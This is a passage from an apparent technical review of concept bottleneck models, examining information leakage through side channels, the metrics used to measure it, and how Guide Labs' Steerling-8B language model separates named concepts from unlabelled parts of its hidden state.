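| 8 | 0.13 / 0.88 | 0.53 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.03 / 0.86 | 0.30 / 0.57 | 0.21 / 0.54 |
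| 32 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.27 / 0.60 |
| 64 | – | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.14 / 0.55 |

The researchers conclude that mutual information predicts the outcome well except for small side channels, and that correlation is the weaker predictor. That is true of CIFAR-100 and OAI, but on CUB correlation did better at five of the seven widths, including 32 units.

The high r² values on CIFAR-100 are also weaker evidence than they appear. One group of networks was trained to minimise CLUB's estimate, and that group also did far better than the rest with correct concepts. A variable that recorded only whether a network had the mutual-information penalty would separate the groups just as well. Applied to the average accuracies in the earlier table (72, 73, 68 and 83), this yes/no variable has an r² of 0.89, slightly higher than any the estimate achieved. On OAI it has an r² of 0.53, against 0.55 for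 the estimate at 64 units. CUB is the only dataset where the estimate seems to be much more informative than the yes/no variable, with an r² of 0.60 against 0.31.

The regressions also use an odd outcome: accuracy with correct concepts, which the same paper shows to be a poor sign of low leakage. Random-concept accuracy would have been a better target because it varies much more between methods. Until someone runs the regressions with that target, a low mutual-information estimate can't replace the tests themselves.

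### Noisy concept labels

The mutual-information penalty failed to help on only one dataset, CUB with its original marks. These marks are so noisy that supplying them lowered the plain bottleneck's accuracy from 47% to 37%. The concept predictor has learned from thousands of photographs, so its estimates probably smooth out the mistakes of individual annotators.

Without a penalty, networks on this dataset made almost no use of their concepts. Randomizing the concepts lowered accuracy only from 76% to 74%, while randomizing the side channel lowered it to 2%. The mutual-information penalty made the network rely somewhat more on its concepts, since randomizing them lowered accuracy to 54%. But the penalty also reduced accuracy in ordinary use to 73%. When given the original marks, the network reached 75%, which was lower than the other networks. Zabounidis and colleagues say that the penalty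 only hurts in this case, because it forces the label predictor to use incorrect concepts.

They explain the result by calling these concepts non-performant, meaning that a bottleneck built on them does about as well as guessing. But the bottleneck reached 37% accuracy even with the raw marks, while guessing among 200 species gives 0.5%. The concepts therefore carry a good deal of information about the species, though the side channel is much better evidence. Many real datasets probably also have useful labels that are less reliable than what a network can learn directly from the picture, so it would be a mistake to treat noisy CUB as a special case.

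It also makes "using the concepts" an awkward goal. A birdwatcher would want a network to give much weight to a careful correction and very little to a hasty annotation. But the network receives the same 0 or 1 for both, and it was trained only on hasty annotations.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Without corrections, the mutual-information penalty lowered accuracy on CUB from 79% to 76% with voted labels and by three percentage points with the original marks. It lowered accuracy on OAI from 72% to 67% but did not lower it on CIFAR-100.

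Some loss of accuracy was likely on the two complete datasets, where the side channel helps mainly by making up for mistakes in the predicted concepts. Without a penalty, the side channel raised accuracy from the bottleneck's 75% to 79% on CUB and from 69% to 72% on OAI.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often people supply corrections. On OAI, the penalty lowers the score by five points without corrections and raises it by 16 with correct concepts. The gain would offset the loss if a doctor supplied all ten concepts for about a quarter of the X-rays. But the plain bottleneck scores higher than the penalised network in both cases, with 69% against 67% without corrections and 96% against 94% with correct concepts. A developer whose concepts are complete can avoid the problem by leaving out the side channel.

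The penalty matters most when the concepts are incomplete but accurately labelled, and CIFAR-100 is the benchmark's only example. The model trained with the penalty does very well there, reaching 60% accuracy against the bottleneck's 11% while depending strongly on the concepts. But CIFAR-100 is a favourable case, because the missing information separates cleanly from the superclass, and bird species rarely divide that cleanly.

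It is also a little puzzling that the penalty did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-100. The plain bottleneck scored 11% with predicted superclasses and 20% with true ones, so its concept predictor was right for roughly 55% of pictures. A network with that concept predictor could not exceed 55% if it always chose a class from the most likely superclass, yet the penalised network reached 60%. Perhaps the penalised network had a better concept predictor because training the side channel also improved layers that the two share. The side channel may instead have kept a little concept information and used it to help choose between two superclasses when the concept predictor gave them similar probabilities. In that case, complete independence would have lowered accuracy somewhat here as well.

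In their 2026 journal paper, Zabounidis and colleagues make the stronger claim that the mutual-information penalty restores reliance on the concepts "without sacrificing predictive performance". They report this for CIFAR-100, CUB, OAI, CelebA and AA2, which is apparently the AwA2 set of animal photographs. They also introduce metrics for the overlap and its effects on interpretability, concept importance and corrections. Zabounidis's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Enhancing Concept-Based Decision Making in AI Models with Disentanglement*, makes the same claim about the same five datasets, so it does not independently confirm the paper.

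The 2023 figures support the claim on CIFAR-100. On CUB, they support it only in comparison with the plain bottleneck, which the penalised network beat by a point. On OAI, the penalised network did worse than both the bottleneck and the unpenalised network. A hospital would notice a five-point loss in grading arthritis, so "without sacrificing" is too strong as a general description of the method.

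Other ways of making networks respond to their concepts may reduce accuracy less. Debot and Marra's reliance penalty lowered accuracy only a little when the concepts were complete and the label predictor was flexible. When Marcou and colleagues added L_int, accuracy without corrections rose from 64.4% to 68.2% on CUB with 22 concepts, and stayed at about 92% on AwA2 with nine. Nobody has compared these methods with the mutual-information penalty on the same networks using random concepts, the test that showed the clearest differences between the penalties.

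Comparing accuracy losses across papers is risky because the differences are small. Marcou and colleagues trained an ordinary network without concepts on each version of CUB, and it scored 68.6% on the version with the full set of concepts and 64.8% on the version with the reduced set. Removing concept labels shouldn't affect a network that never uses them, so something else in the setup accounted for a difference of almost four points, which is more than the total accuracy lost to the penalty on CUB.

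## Whether the concepts keep their meaning

On CIFAR-100, the mutual-information penalty made a network use its concept values, but this doesn't show what the values represent. Suppose a "yellow legs" value responds to the shape of a bird's head, because head shape and leg colour are correlated in the training photographs. Even if the label predictor relies completely on that value and the side channel is independent of it, a birdwatcher would be wrong to read it as describing the legs.

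In this section, a concept value keeps its meaning if it matches the true concept on new inputs, responds to the part of the input that the concept's name refers to, and holds no information beyond the concept. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* requires accurate detection and no extra information. The value must also depend on the right part of the input, because a value that describes a bird's legs but is based on its head will be wrong for any bird with an unusual combination of the two.

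### Concept accuracy

Most papers report concept accuracy, the share of concept labels that a network gets right after rounding its values to 0 or 1. When most concepts are rare, a useless network can score well. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures of three playing cards, with each of the 52 cards as a concept. A network that predicted "absent" for every card would get 94% of the labels right.

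Average accuracy also hides failures on single concepts. *Measuring What Matters* introduces a benchmark of cartoon robots of two made-up types. The researchers chose how body parts determine the type, so they know which concepts matter. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the detector for "has knees" does no better than chance. The researchers compared corrections from a simulated expert and from a language model, each right on about 80% of concepts. The expert's corrections gave a plain bottleneck 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections. The language model's gave only 11%, because its answers about knees were guesses. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the two results changed places.

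Rounding also hides extra information in the concept values. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) trained a network on simple artificial pictures, 75% of which had a background colour that matched their class. On test pictures without these backgrounds, the network predicted the concepts about as well as one trained on clean pictures, but it struggled to predict the class, even though the concepts fully determine it. Its concept values probably also encoded the background colour, which its label predictor had probably come to depend on.

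### Which part of the picture a concept depends on

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a chosen value in a network. Integrated gradients makes one by gradually changing a blank or noisy picture into the real one and adding up how the value responds to each pixel along the way. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to bottlenecks trained on CUB. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird. The maps for leg colour missed the leg, both with this method and with two others.

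Independently trained models had the same problem as jointly trained ones. In independent training the task loss never reaches the concept predictor, so it can't have caused the problem by pushing species information into the concepts. The voted labels are a better explanation. They give all birds of a species the same leg colour, so a network can predict leg colour by recognising the species from its head. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different bird concepts often share nearly the same map, and that a network can predict a concept when the body part isn't visible.

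Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that saliency methods might be unsuited to concept models, in which case a misplaced map would be weak evidence about the network. Furby and colleagues' playing-card experiment is a useful check on this, although it used a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation. When the cards appeared in many combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the correct card. For a network trained without a concept loss, the figure was 30% to 40%, about the level expected by chance with three cards. Saliency maps can therefore highlight the right region when a network uses it.

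In another version, each of six poker hands always contained the same three cards. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than in the other two versions, but most concepts no longer pointed to their own card. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network had no way to learn which was which. The four of clubs appeared in two hands, and the network did locate it.

Results on real images were weaker. On chest X-rays with 13 medical findings as concepts, Furby and colleagues compared the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. When each X-ray had its own labels, the maps differed between findings, but even the best findings had slightly less than 40% of their positive relevance inside the outline. This figure is hard to judge without knowing the size of the outlines, because an outline covering a third of the image would contain about a third of the relevance by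 chance. The training labels were also extracted by software from doctors' reports, and concept accuracy was only 75%.

Editing an image tests what a concept value depends on more directly than drawing a saliency map does. If a "leg colour" value changes when someone alters only the background, it depends on more than the legs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* studies this kind of robustness, which it calls locality, and treats it as related to leakage but separate.

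A side-channel penalty can't repair a concept that training never distinguished from the others, which limits what the earlier benchmark shows for CUB with voted labels. With the mutual-information penalty, the network relied much more on values named after bird parts, but those values may largely be evidence about the species as a whole.

### Extra information and purity scores

A simple way to test for extra information is to check whether a model's value for a concept predicts the label better than the true value does. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade knee X-rays from a single concept, with a separate model for each of ten concepts. With the concept's true value, the error in the grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. When the concept and grade predictors were trained jointly, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A value labelled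 as one clinical sign therefore held nearly all the information about the grade that the network could extract. When the predictors were trained independently, the error ranged from 0.58 to 0.79, much closer to the range for the true values.

Purity scores instead measure information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call a concept value pure if it predicts the other concepts as well as its true label would, and no better. This definition allows concepts to be correlated, as black wings and black tails are in birds.

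To compute the oracle impurity score, they train a small network for every pair of concepts to predict concept j from the value of concept i. The resulting AUCs form a table P. They then build a second table, P₀, from the true labels. With k concepts, the score is

OIS = (2/k) · √(Σᵢⱼ (Pᵢⱼ − P₀ᵢⱼ)²).

It is 0 when the tables match and can't exceed 1.

One test of the oracle impurity score used made-up values for five yes/no concepts. In the pure version, a present concept had a random value between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one had a random value between 0 and 0.05. In the impure version, each range was divided into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so each value also encoded those concepts. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 gives perfect concept accuracy in both versions. The oracle impurity score was 4.7% for the pure values and 22.6% for the impure ones. Three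 of four older measures, taken from research on separating the factors that generate data, did not differ significantly between the two versions.

But a score of 22.6% is far too low for slots whose values contain every other concept. The true concepts were mildly correlated, so one predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58. A perfect reader of the slots would raise all 20 of these AUCs to 1, which would give a score of about 75%. The small networks scored less than a third of that, so a low score may only mean that the code was hard to read.

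Information about a concept can also be spread over several values, even when each value alone reveals little. The niche impurity score discards every value whose correlation with a concept exceeds a threshold, predicts the concept from the rest, and averages the AUC over concepts and thresholds. The score was 66% for the pure values and 72% for the impure ones. The pure values scored well above 50%, probably because the true concepts were correlated with each other, which the score doesn't correct for.

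Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that impure models performed badly when their concepts were corrected. On artificial images, correcting randomly chosen concepts improved a model that passes on probabilities but harmed one that passes on raw scores, which had worse purity. Because these two models need different correction procedures, the researchers also compared two raw-score models whose label predictors differed in size, and again the one with worse purity did worse. These results are encouraging, but they come from only two comparisons.

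The oracle score can be misleading because it counts differences between the tables in either direction. Furby and colleagues tested two card models on the same poker hands. The model trained on random hands scored 0.21 and the one trained on poker hands scored 0.19. They attribute the random-hand model's slightly higher score to its lack of correlations that exist in poker hands, which is not a leak. The model with fixed hands scored 0.26, a small increase given how badly its maps missed the cards. Both purity scores also need labels for whatever leaks, so neither would detect an unlabelled beak shape encoded in a wing value.

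### Leakage scores based on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues use two scores, the concepts-task leakage already defined and interconcept leakage. For two different concepts i and j, and leaving out a scaling by entropy, interconcept leakage is

max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)).

A nearest-neighbour estimator estimates the mutual information between two quantities. For each example, it finds the distance to the third-nearest example using both quantities together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each quantity alone. Among 1,000 examples, two unrelated quantities typically give counts of about 55, while two identical ones give about 3. Low counts therefore mean high mutual information. Unlike a purity score, the estimate doesn't depend on how well a small network trains.

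Parisini and colleagues report that both scores strongly predict how models behave under corrections and are more reliable than earlier measures. They varied the weight of the concept loss, the encoding of the concepts, the number of missing concepts and the flexibility of the label predictor. Concept embedding models leaked substantially whatever the settings. The weight of the concept loss affects both leakage and the response to corrections, so it may explain some of the link between the two.

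Makonnen and colleagues estimate I(Y;ĉ|c) with two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other also receives the predicted values. They adjust both classifiers so that confidence matches accuracy, then take the difference between the average log losses on new data as the estimate.

For the doctored wing value, the first classifier's loss is 1 bit and the second's should be zero. If the second fits badly and has a loss of 1.1 bits, the estimate is −0.1 bits, although true mutual information can't be negative. Makonnen and colleagues got some negative estimates, but when they generated data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates usually followed it. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the steadiest of the three kinds of classifier they tried.

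These scores can give completely different results for the same value. The table shows each score for the doctored wing value, assuming perfect estimates. In the last column, beak shape is also a labelled concept with its own clean value.

| Measure | Only wing colour is labelled | Beak shape is labelled too |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Oracle impurity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Concepts-task leakage, averaged | 0.5 | 0.25 |
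| Interconcept leakage | No pair to compare | 1 bit |
| Makonnen and colleagues' measure | 1 bit | 0 |

Makonnen and colleagues' measure drops to zero in the last column because the true concepts already determine the species, so the wing value adds no information about it. But the wing value still reveals the beak, and correcting the wing value could change the prediction in unexpected ways.

Only concepts-task leakage is above zero in both columns, but it can still miss leaks. A "red wing" value that recorded the beak and nothing about the wing would score 0, because beak and wing each supply one bit about the species. Concept accuracy would reveal the problem, since the value would be right only half the time. Averaging also dilutes leaks. If one of 112 values were doctored, it would add only 0.5/112, or 0.004, to the score.

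### Clean values that the model doesn't use

A network can also get good leakage scores by not using its concepts. The robot benchmark compares four designs using concept labels that cover only six of the ten foot shapes in the test pictures. The energy-based model had almost no measured leakage because it predicts the label from the image. Training is therefore unlikely to put extra task information into its concept values, which don't determine the label.

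*Measuring What Matters* also reports a test that exposes this. The researchers "correct" a model's concepts with its own answers, rounded to 0 or 1. The yes-or-no answers stay the same, so the final prediction shouldn't change if the model uses only the rounded concepts. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the corrected robots.

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Own answers | True concepts |
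|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The energy-based model had the lowest leakage scores, yet it lost six points of accuracy when it received its own concept predictions as corrections. Any correction makes it switch from predicting from the image to predicting from its concepts, and that switch reduces accuracy even when the concepts stay the same. The plain bottleneck had about 30 times as much concepts-task leakage but lost no accuracy. Its label predictor learned from true 0/1 concepts and probably receives rounded values, so it never gets the extra information in the detector's raw output. The leakage scores come from a single training run, but the gap between these two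 designs is very large.

A leakage score measures what information a value contains, and the own-answers test measures whether the prediction depends on anything that rounding removes. A new classifier could identify the shape of unfamiliar feet from the concept embedding model's vectors with 99% accuracy, but the model's own label predictor made little use of that information.

The same problem occurs in networks with side channels. If the side channel determines nearly every answer, the concept values may stay free of leaked information because adding it would barely reduce the training loss. Making the network rely on its concepts can then worsen the leakage scores, as when the reliance penalty in the earlier example pushed beak information into the wing value. Evaluations should therefore pair leakage scores with a random-concept test.

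Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, examine the decision rather than the concept values. Their metric, Irrelevant Concept Contribution, tests whether a decision draws on irrelevant concepts, such as "hooked beak" when the bird's beak is straight. They argue that networks can match the best image classifiers on common datasets while using only relevant concepts. They call their metric the first to quantify leakage directly, although the two mutual-information measures above appeared earlier that year. A relevance check would probably miss the doctored wing value, because wing colour is relevant to the species.

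### Concepts labelled by a machine

The own-answers test matters most for concepts without human labels. In a "label-free" bottleneck, CLIP scores how well each picture matches a written concept, and these scores replace human labels. On 25 bird species from CUB, *Measuring What Matters* compares this design with a bottleneck trained on human labels. Before any corrections, the label-free model was 84.8% accurate and the human-label model 39.6%. With every concept set to its true value, the label-free model fell to 44.5% and the human-label model rose to 70.6%.

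Noise in CUB's original marks does not explain why corrections failed to help the label-free model, because the human-labelled model received the same marks and improved by 31 points. On the robots, setting a label-free model's concepts to its own rounded answers lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 points when they were set to the true concepts. Most of the harm there came from erasing fine detail in the scores rather than from changing any concept. The bird comparison is from one training run, but corrections also helped only the human-labelled model on skin-lesion photographs with concepts marked by clinicians.

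Most of the label-free bird model's accuracy depended on something that the names of its listed properties don't describe. A user who saw those properties alongside an accurate prediction could easily assume that they explained it.

### How training methods affect the scores

Of the possible causes of leakage, a low weight on the concept loss has the best evidence. Parisini and colleagues identify it as one cause, and Makonnen and colleagues found in a preliminary test that their leakage measure responded to this weight as expected in jointly trained soft models.

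Information-bottleneck training also reduced leakage, but Almudévar and colleagues and Galliamov and colleagues used different measures, so their results aren't directly comparable.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the values in Chen and colleagues' concept whitening design were at least as impure as those of methods that never receive concept labels. This fits the earlier example in which whitening mixed breast colour with the colour of the underparts. This result doesn't directly test whitening between concepts and a side channel, because concept whitening has no side channel of the kind used in the robot-tag game.

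There is little evidence on whether concepts keep their meaning under the other side-channel penalties. Parisini and colleagues didn't test any of them, and the 2023 benchmark by Zabounidis and colleagues measured accuracy and the overlap between the two channels, but not the purity of the concept values. Their training method doesn't let the task loss update the concept predictor, which should limit the harm. But if an independence penalty can also adjust the concept values, a network could reduce the penalty by making "red wing" a slightly worse measure of red wings. The concept loss would counteract this, and the net effect probably depends on the weights of the two losses.

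### Human readers

None of these measures involves a person looking at a concept and saying what it means. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues asked researchers to show concepts to domain experts. The radiologists' outlines partly meet that request, since researchers can use them to compare a network's evidence with where an expert sees the finding, but the radiologists didn't judge the networks' explanations. The expert in the robot benchmark is a random process that is right 80% of the time.

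Espinosa Zarlenga argues that evidence of leakage harming interpretability is often inconclusive. This criticism is fair if interpretability means how well people understand a model, because the experiments here measure the behaviour of networks. There is stronger evidence that leakage makes models harder to correct, since some label-free models lose accuracy when someone enters the right concepts. This problem does not depend on how well users understand the model.

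A study with people could reuse the robots, which come from a psychology experiment by Williams and Lombrozo on how explanations help people discover categories. Researchers could show participants a network's concept values, let them edit the robot's picture, and ask them to predict how each value will change. If "pointy feet" also encodes the head, participants should make more mistakes when they edit the head.

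## Whether the methods hold in large language models

Most of the networks described so far classify images using 112 named concepts or fewer. A language model chooses each word from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and no practical list of concepts determines that choice. The model therefore needs a much larger side channel than a bird classifier does, so more information can leak through it.

The main model for testing these methods at this scale is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that the start-up Guide Labs released in February 2026. The company built named concepts into the model from the start of training and describes the method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Nearly all the results below are the company's own.

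### Splitting the hidden state

At each position in a text, a language model computes a hidden state h, which in Steerling is a list of 4,096 numbers. The output head then gives every possible token y (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. The logit is h·W_y, the dot product of h and W_y, a list of weights for that token.

Steerling splits the hidden state before this step:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

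The known part, k̂, comes from 33,732 named concepts, such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". A small network, the known head, gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each activation by a learned vector for that concept and adds up the results. The unknown part, û, works the same way but uses 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is what the other two parts leave out. Only k̂ is a concept channel, so û and ε together form the side channel.

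Because the output head is linear, every logit splits in the same way:

logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

Suppose the tenancy concept would add 4 to the logit of "landlord" at full strength, but its activation is 0.5, so it adds 2. If the unknown part also adds 2 and the remainder adds 1, the logit is 5. Setting the tenancy activation to zero and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the logit to exactly 3. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each position, so a reader has at most 160 concept terms to inspect instead of more than 130,000.

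### Labels for whole passages

A trillion tokens are too many to label by hand, so Guide Labs used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label all 11 billion passages in the training data.

Each label means that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, which for web text is about 150 tokens long. It doesn't mark the words that express the concept. Training therefore combines the concept's activations kₜ at all the tokens in the passage:

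P(concept occurs) = 1 − ∏(1 − kₜ).

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three tokens, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93, so one strong activation is enough to make the result high.

The true concepts are the same for every word in a passage. They can indicate that the passage is about tenancy law, but not whether the next word is "tenant" or "landlord". This concept set is very incomplete by the definition used earlier.

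The company asked people whether its concept names made sense. Eight raters saw lists of words that are unusually common in text with a given label, then scored how well different names fitted each list. Across 34 concepts, the company's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other people wrote for the same lists averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the library is readable, but it doesn't test the model, because the word lists came from the labelled text and not from Steerling's activations.

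### Keeping the side channel separate

In 2024, Aya Ismail and other researchers introduced concept bottleneck generative models, which also have an unlabelled channel beside the concepts. These models use an orthogonality loss, which can leave the same information in both channels. Ismail later co-founded Guide Labs, whose model Steerling instead uses the cross-covariance penalty of Andersson and colleagues.

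This independence loss reduces the covariance between k̂ and û. Its gradient reaches only the unknown head, the small network that produces the activations of the discovered concepts. The loss therefore can't reduce the covariance by making the named concepts less accurate.

A second loss trains the unknown head to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the contribution of the true concepts. The two losses conflict when what is left still correlates with the concepts, because one rewards the unknown head for including it and the other penalises this. Anything the unknown head leaves out goes into the remainder, which the independence loss did not cover during pretraining.

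Guide Labs also applied dropout to the remainder so that the model would learn to predict with less of it. The company also replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, at every step at first and at half of the steps by the middle of pretraining.

A smaller experiment, in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, shows why the true concepts matter. The company reduced the rate to zero instead of one half. Language performance was the same, but the concepts lost much of their meaning. A language model rated how well the words that each concept promotes fit its name, and the average was about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. As in the small classifiers, the task loss did not favor the version with meaningful concepts.

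### The late rise in the independence loss

The independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of Steerling's pretraining, then rose sharply and peaked at about 2.7. Guide Labs blames two training schedules. Steerling learns by filling in masked tokens, and the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80% over the run, so towards the end the model had little text to work from. By then it was also receiving fewer true concepts and relying more on its own predictions. The company thinks these changes led the known and unknown heads to hold overlapping information. It had seen no sign of this in its small-scale experiments.

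Part of the rise may simply reflect larger values in the two parts, because the company doesn't divide the loss by their variances. If both parts' values grew by 30% and their correlation stayed the same, the loss would almost triple (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9). The concepts' measured contribution to the logits did rise during the same period, which fits this explanation. The absolute level of the loss is also hard to interpret, because the printed formula gives higher values for larger batches of tokens.

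Guide Labs then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens to fix this and other problems. In this mid-training phase, it drew the masking rate uniformly at random, phased out the true concepts and raised the dropout rate on the remainder from 0.1 to 0.3. It also split the independence loss into two equal terms, one for û and one for ε, because the original loss no longer constrained the remainder.

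The table compares the results with forecasts that the company made from small models.

| Measure | Forecast | After pretraining | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.91 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution, 0 to 1 | 0.919 | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Fit between concept names and promoted words, 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 |

The company credits the two-term penalty for the fall from 1.91 to 1.55. But mid-training also limited the unknown head to its 128 strongest concepts at each position. In small models, a similar final phase reduced the independence loss by a factor of 3 to 10, which the company attributes partly to limiting the number of active concepts. The new penalty may therefore explain only part of the fall.

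The forecasts were fairly good considering that Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest small-model runs. In the small models, all of these measures improved with compute, which partly supports the company's claim that larger models can be more interpretable. However, the independence loss got worse during the largest run, and its final value is still above the near-zero level of the run's first two thirds.

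The loss in ability seems moderate. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The models also differ in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts.

### What the exact decomposition proves

When Guide Labs released Steerling, commenters on online forums objected that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its output. The company replied that the concepts feed directly into a linear output head, so anyone can calculate the effect of each concept on each logit.

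This answers part of the objection, because changing a concept's activation while keeping û and ε fixed must change the logit by the calculated amount. But the decomposition would be just as exact if the model didn't need its named concepts, because the remainder is calculated by subtraction. In the "landlord" example, suppose the known head misses the tenancy concept and outputs 0 instead of 0.5. The remainder then grows from 1 to 3 and the logit is still 5, so the decomposition is still exact even though the tenancy concept contributes nothing to it.

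When the model uses its own concept predictions and no dropout is applied, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the known head's output has no effect on which token the model predicts. Dropout on the remainder breaks this identity and rewards the model for putting useful information into its concepts. It doesn't favour named concepts over discovered ones, though, so the discovered concepts could still carry most of that information.

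A random-concept test would help. Researchers could give Steerling the known concepts of a different passage, keep the other two parts fixed, and measure how often its predictions follow the supplied topic. None of the company's four interpretability metrics includes a test with wrong concepts.

### How much comes from named concepts

The company's concept contribution measure adds the sizes of the known and unknown contributions to a logit and divides by the total size of all three:

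(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

For "landlord" this is (2 + 2)/5 = 80%, although the named concepts supply only 40%. Steerling's average of 0.876 therefore doesn't measure how much of its output comes from named concepts.

Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, tested the February release on one sentence, "Python is a popular programming language". Known concepts accounted for only 7% to 18% of the output at each token, and discovered concepts made up most of the rest. These figures are rough, and Morishige doesn't explain how they were calculated. If they are typical, over 80% of the model's output passes through what a concept bottleneck researcher would call a side channel.

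The contribution measure can also be high when the concepts make no difference to the prediction. If the known part adds 5 to a logit, the unknown part subtracts 5, and the remainder adds 1, the measure is 10/11, or 91%, but the logit is 1, the same as with the remainder alone. A part that adds the same amount to every token's logit also counts toward the measure, although it can't change which token the model chooses.

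Many of the discovered concepts probably give a reader useful information too, as Guide Labs would argue. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) names each one from the tokens it promotes most. Examples include British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On the company's coherence score, discovered concepts mostly fall between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones. However, Guide Labs names the discovered concepts after training, so no loss ties a concept to its name or stops it from carrying other information.

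The evidence on the remainder is mixed. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design that had no remainder and was nearly as accurate as ordinary models. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the company trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a remainder, the model's language-modelling loss was worse from the start and never recovered. The HellaSwag result mentioned earlier comes from the same experiment. The company kept the remainder because it didn't know how much performance a larger model would lose without it.

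The design of the unknown head may explain why that model did so badly. To save memory, the company confines the vectors of all discovered concepts to 256 dimensions, while the hidden state in this experiment had 2,304. Without a remainder, the model has no unlabelled path through the other dimensions. In a separate test, removing this restriction raised the concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90, which suggests that the remainder partly compensates for the unknown head's limited dimensions.

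### Overlap that a linear penalty misses

Guide Labs says that a linear penalty is the right kind for a linear output head. If k̂ and û have zero covariance, their contributions to any logit do too. A reader can then add up the two contributions without counting the same linear pattern twice.

However, the model chooses a token by comparing logits, which isn't a linear operation, so the zero-covariance code from the three-species example would work here too. An unlabelled value could be +1 before "tenant", −1 before "landlord" and 0 in texts on other subjects. The model could then choose between the words without using the named tenancy concept.

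Ismail and colleagues tested for overlap between the known and unlabelled parts of the hidden state by using classifiers to detect concepts from each part. The classifiers did better with the known part in models of every size they tried. This shows that the named concepts are easier to detect from the known part, but the unlabelled part could still contain much of the same information. For example, AUCs of 0.95 and 0.85 would give the known part an advantage of 0.10, even though both parts reveal the concept well.

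An adversary can detect a wider range of codes. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the unlabelled part of a language model. Its concept sets are far smaller than Steerling's. The set for a collection of news articles consists of categories such as world, sport, business and technology.

An adversary for Steerling would have to predict 33,732 concepts. A linear one would need only about 138 million weights (4,096 × 33,732), less than 2% of the model, but it would miss the tenancy code above, so the adversary would also need a hidden layer. Keeping the adversary up to date as the main model changes over a trillion training tokens is probably the harder problem.

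### Steering

Guide Labs tests control mainly by steering, which is different from correcting a concept. To steer towards tenancy law, it adds the tenancy vector to the hidden state in several layers before the split. The vector can then raise the logits of related words even if the known head doesn't detect the concept.

In the pretrained model, the activation stayed near zero for roughly a third of the concepts, mainly less common ones, however strongly the company injected the vector. The known head and the concept vectors have separate weights, so a model can learn how a concept should affect the output without learning to recognise its vector. The company attributes the near-zero activations to the model never having received injected vectors during pretraining.

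It therefore added four short steering phases to mid-training. In these phases, one loss trained the known head to detect the injected concept, and another trained the output head to favour words typical of that concept. A language model then gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The table gives averages over 72 concepts. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low.

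| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Final model, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

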